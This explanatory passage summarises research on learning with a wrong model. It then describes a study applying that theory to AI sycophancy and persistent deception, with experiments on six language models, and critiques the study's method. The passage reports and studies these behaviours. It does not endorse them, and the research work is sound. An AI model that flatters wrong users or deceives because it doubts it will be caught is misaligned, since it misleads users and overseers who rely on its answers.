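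In experiments by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, people rarely replaced a wrong model. According to Fudenberg and Lanzani, participants who saw evidence they couldn't explain made small adjustments but didn't typically arrive at the correct model. Participants also used the results of one action to predict those of others. The worker in the tax example goes wrong in the same way after noticing that the rate rises.

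Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the theory to misbehaviour in AI systems, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). They use Berk–Nash rationalizability, an extension of Berk–Nash equilibrium that also covers behaviour that never settles. Suppose users approve of 80% of honest corrections and 60% of sycophantic answers, but the system assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. A system that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. Its model fits the data exactly, so it can't detect the error until it tries honesty. Xu and colleagues prove that only honesty can last if users approve of it more than half the time and of sycophancy less than half the time. They also derive a case of persistent deception, in which a system can't believe that its chance of being caught is high enough to deter it. The system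 could detect that error, because it gets caught more often than it thinks possible.

They then tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, over 50 rounds with the last ten results in the prompt. In the sycophancy game, the models broadly behaved as predicted, and switched most often when both answers usually failed. A simple habit of repeating what worked and changing what didn't would produce much the same pattern. In the deception game, the prompt limited what the agents could believe. The overconfident agents' prompt included the statement that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so their persistence mainly shows that they followed instructions, not that training produces such beliefs. The theory also assumes a single agent whose environment never changes. That may describe a stretch of training with a fixed reward, but deployed systems face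 users who adapt to them, other AI agents, and developers who change the rewards when they find a problem.
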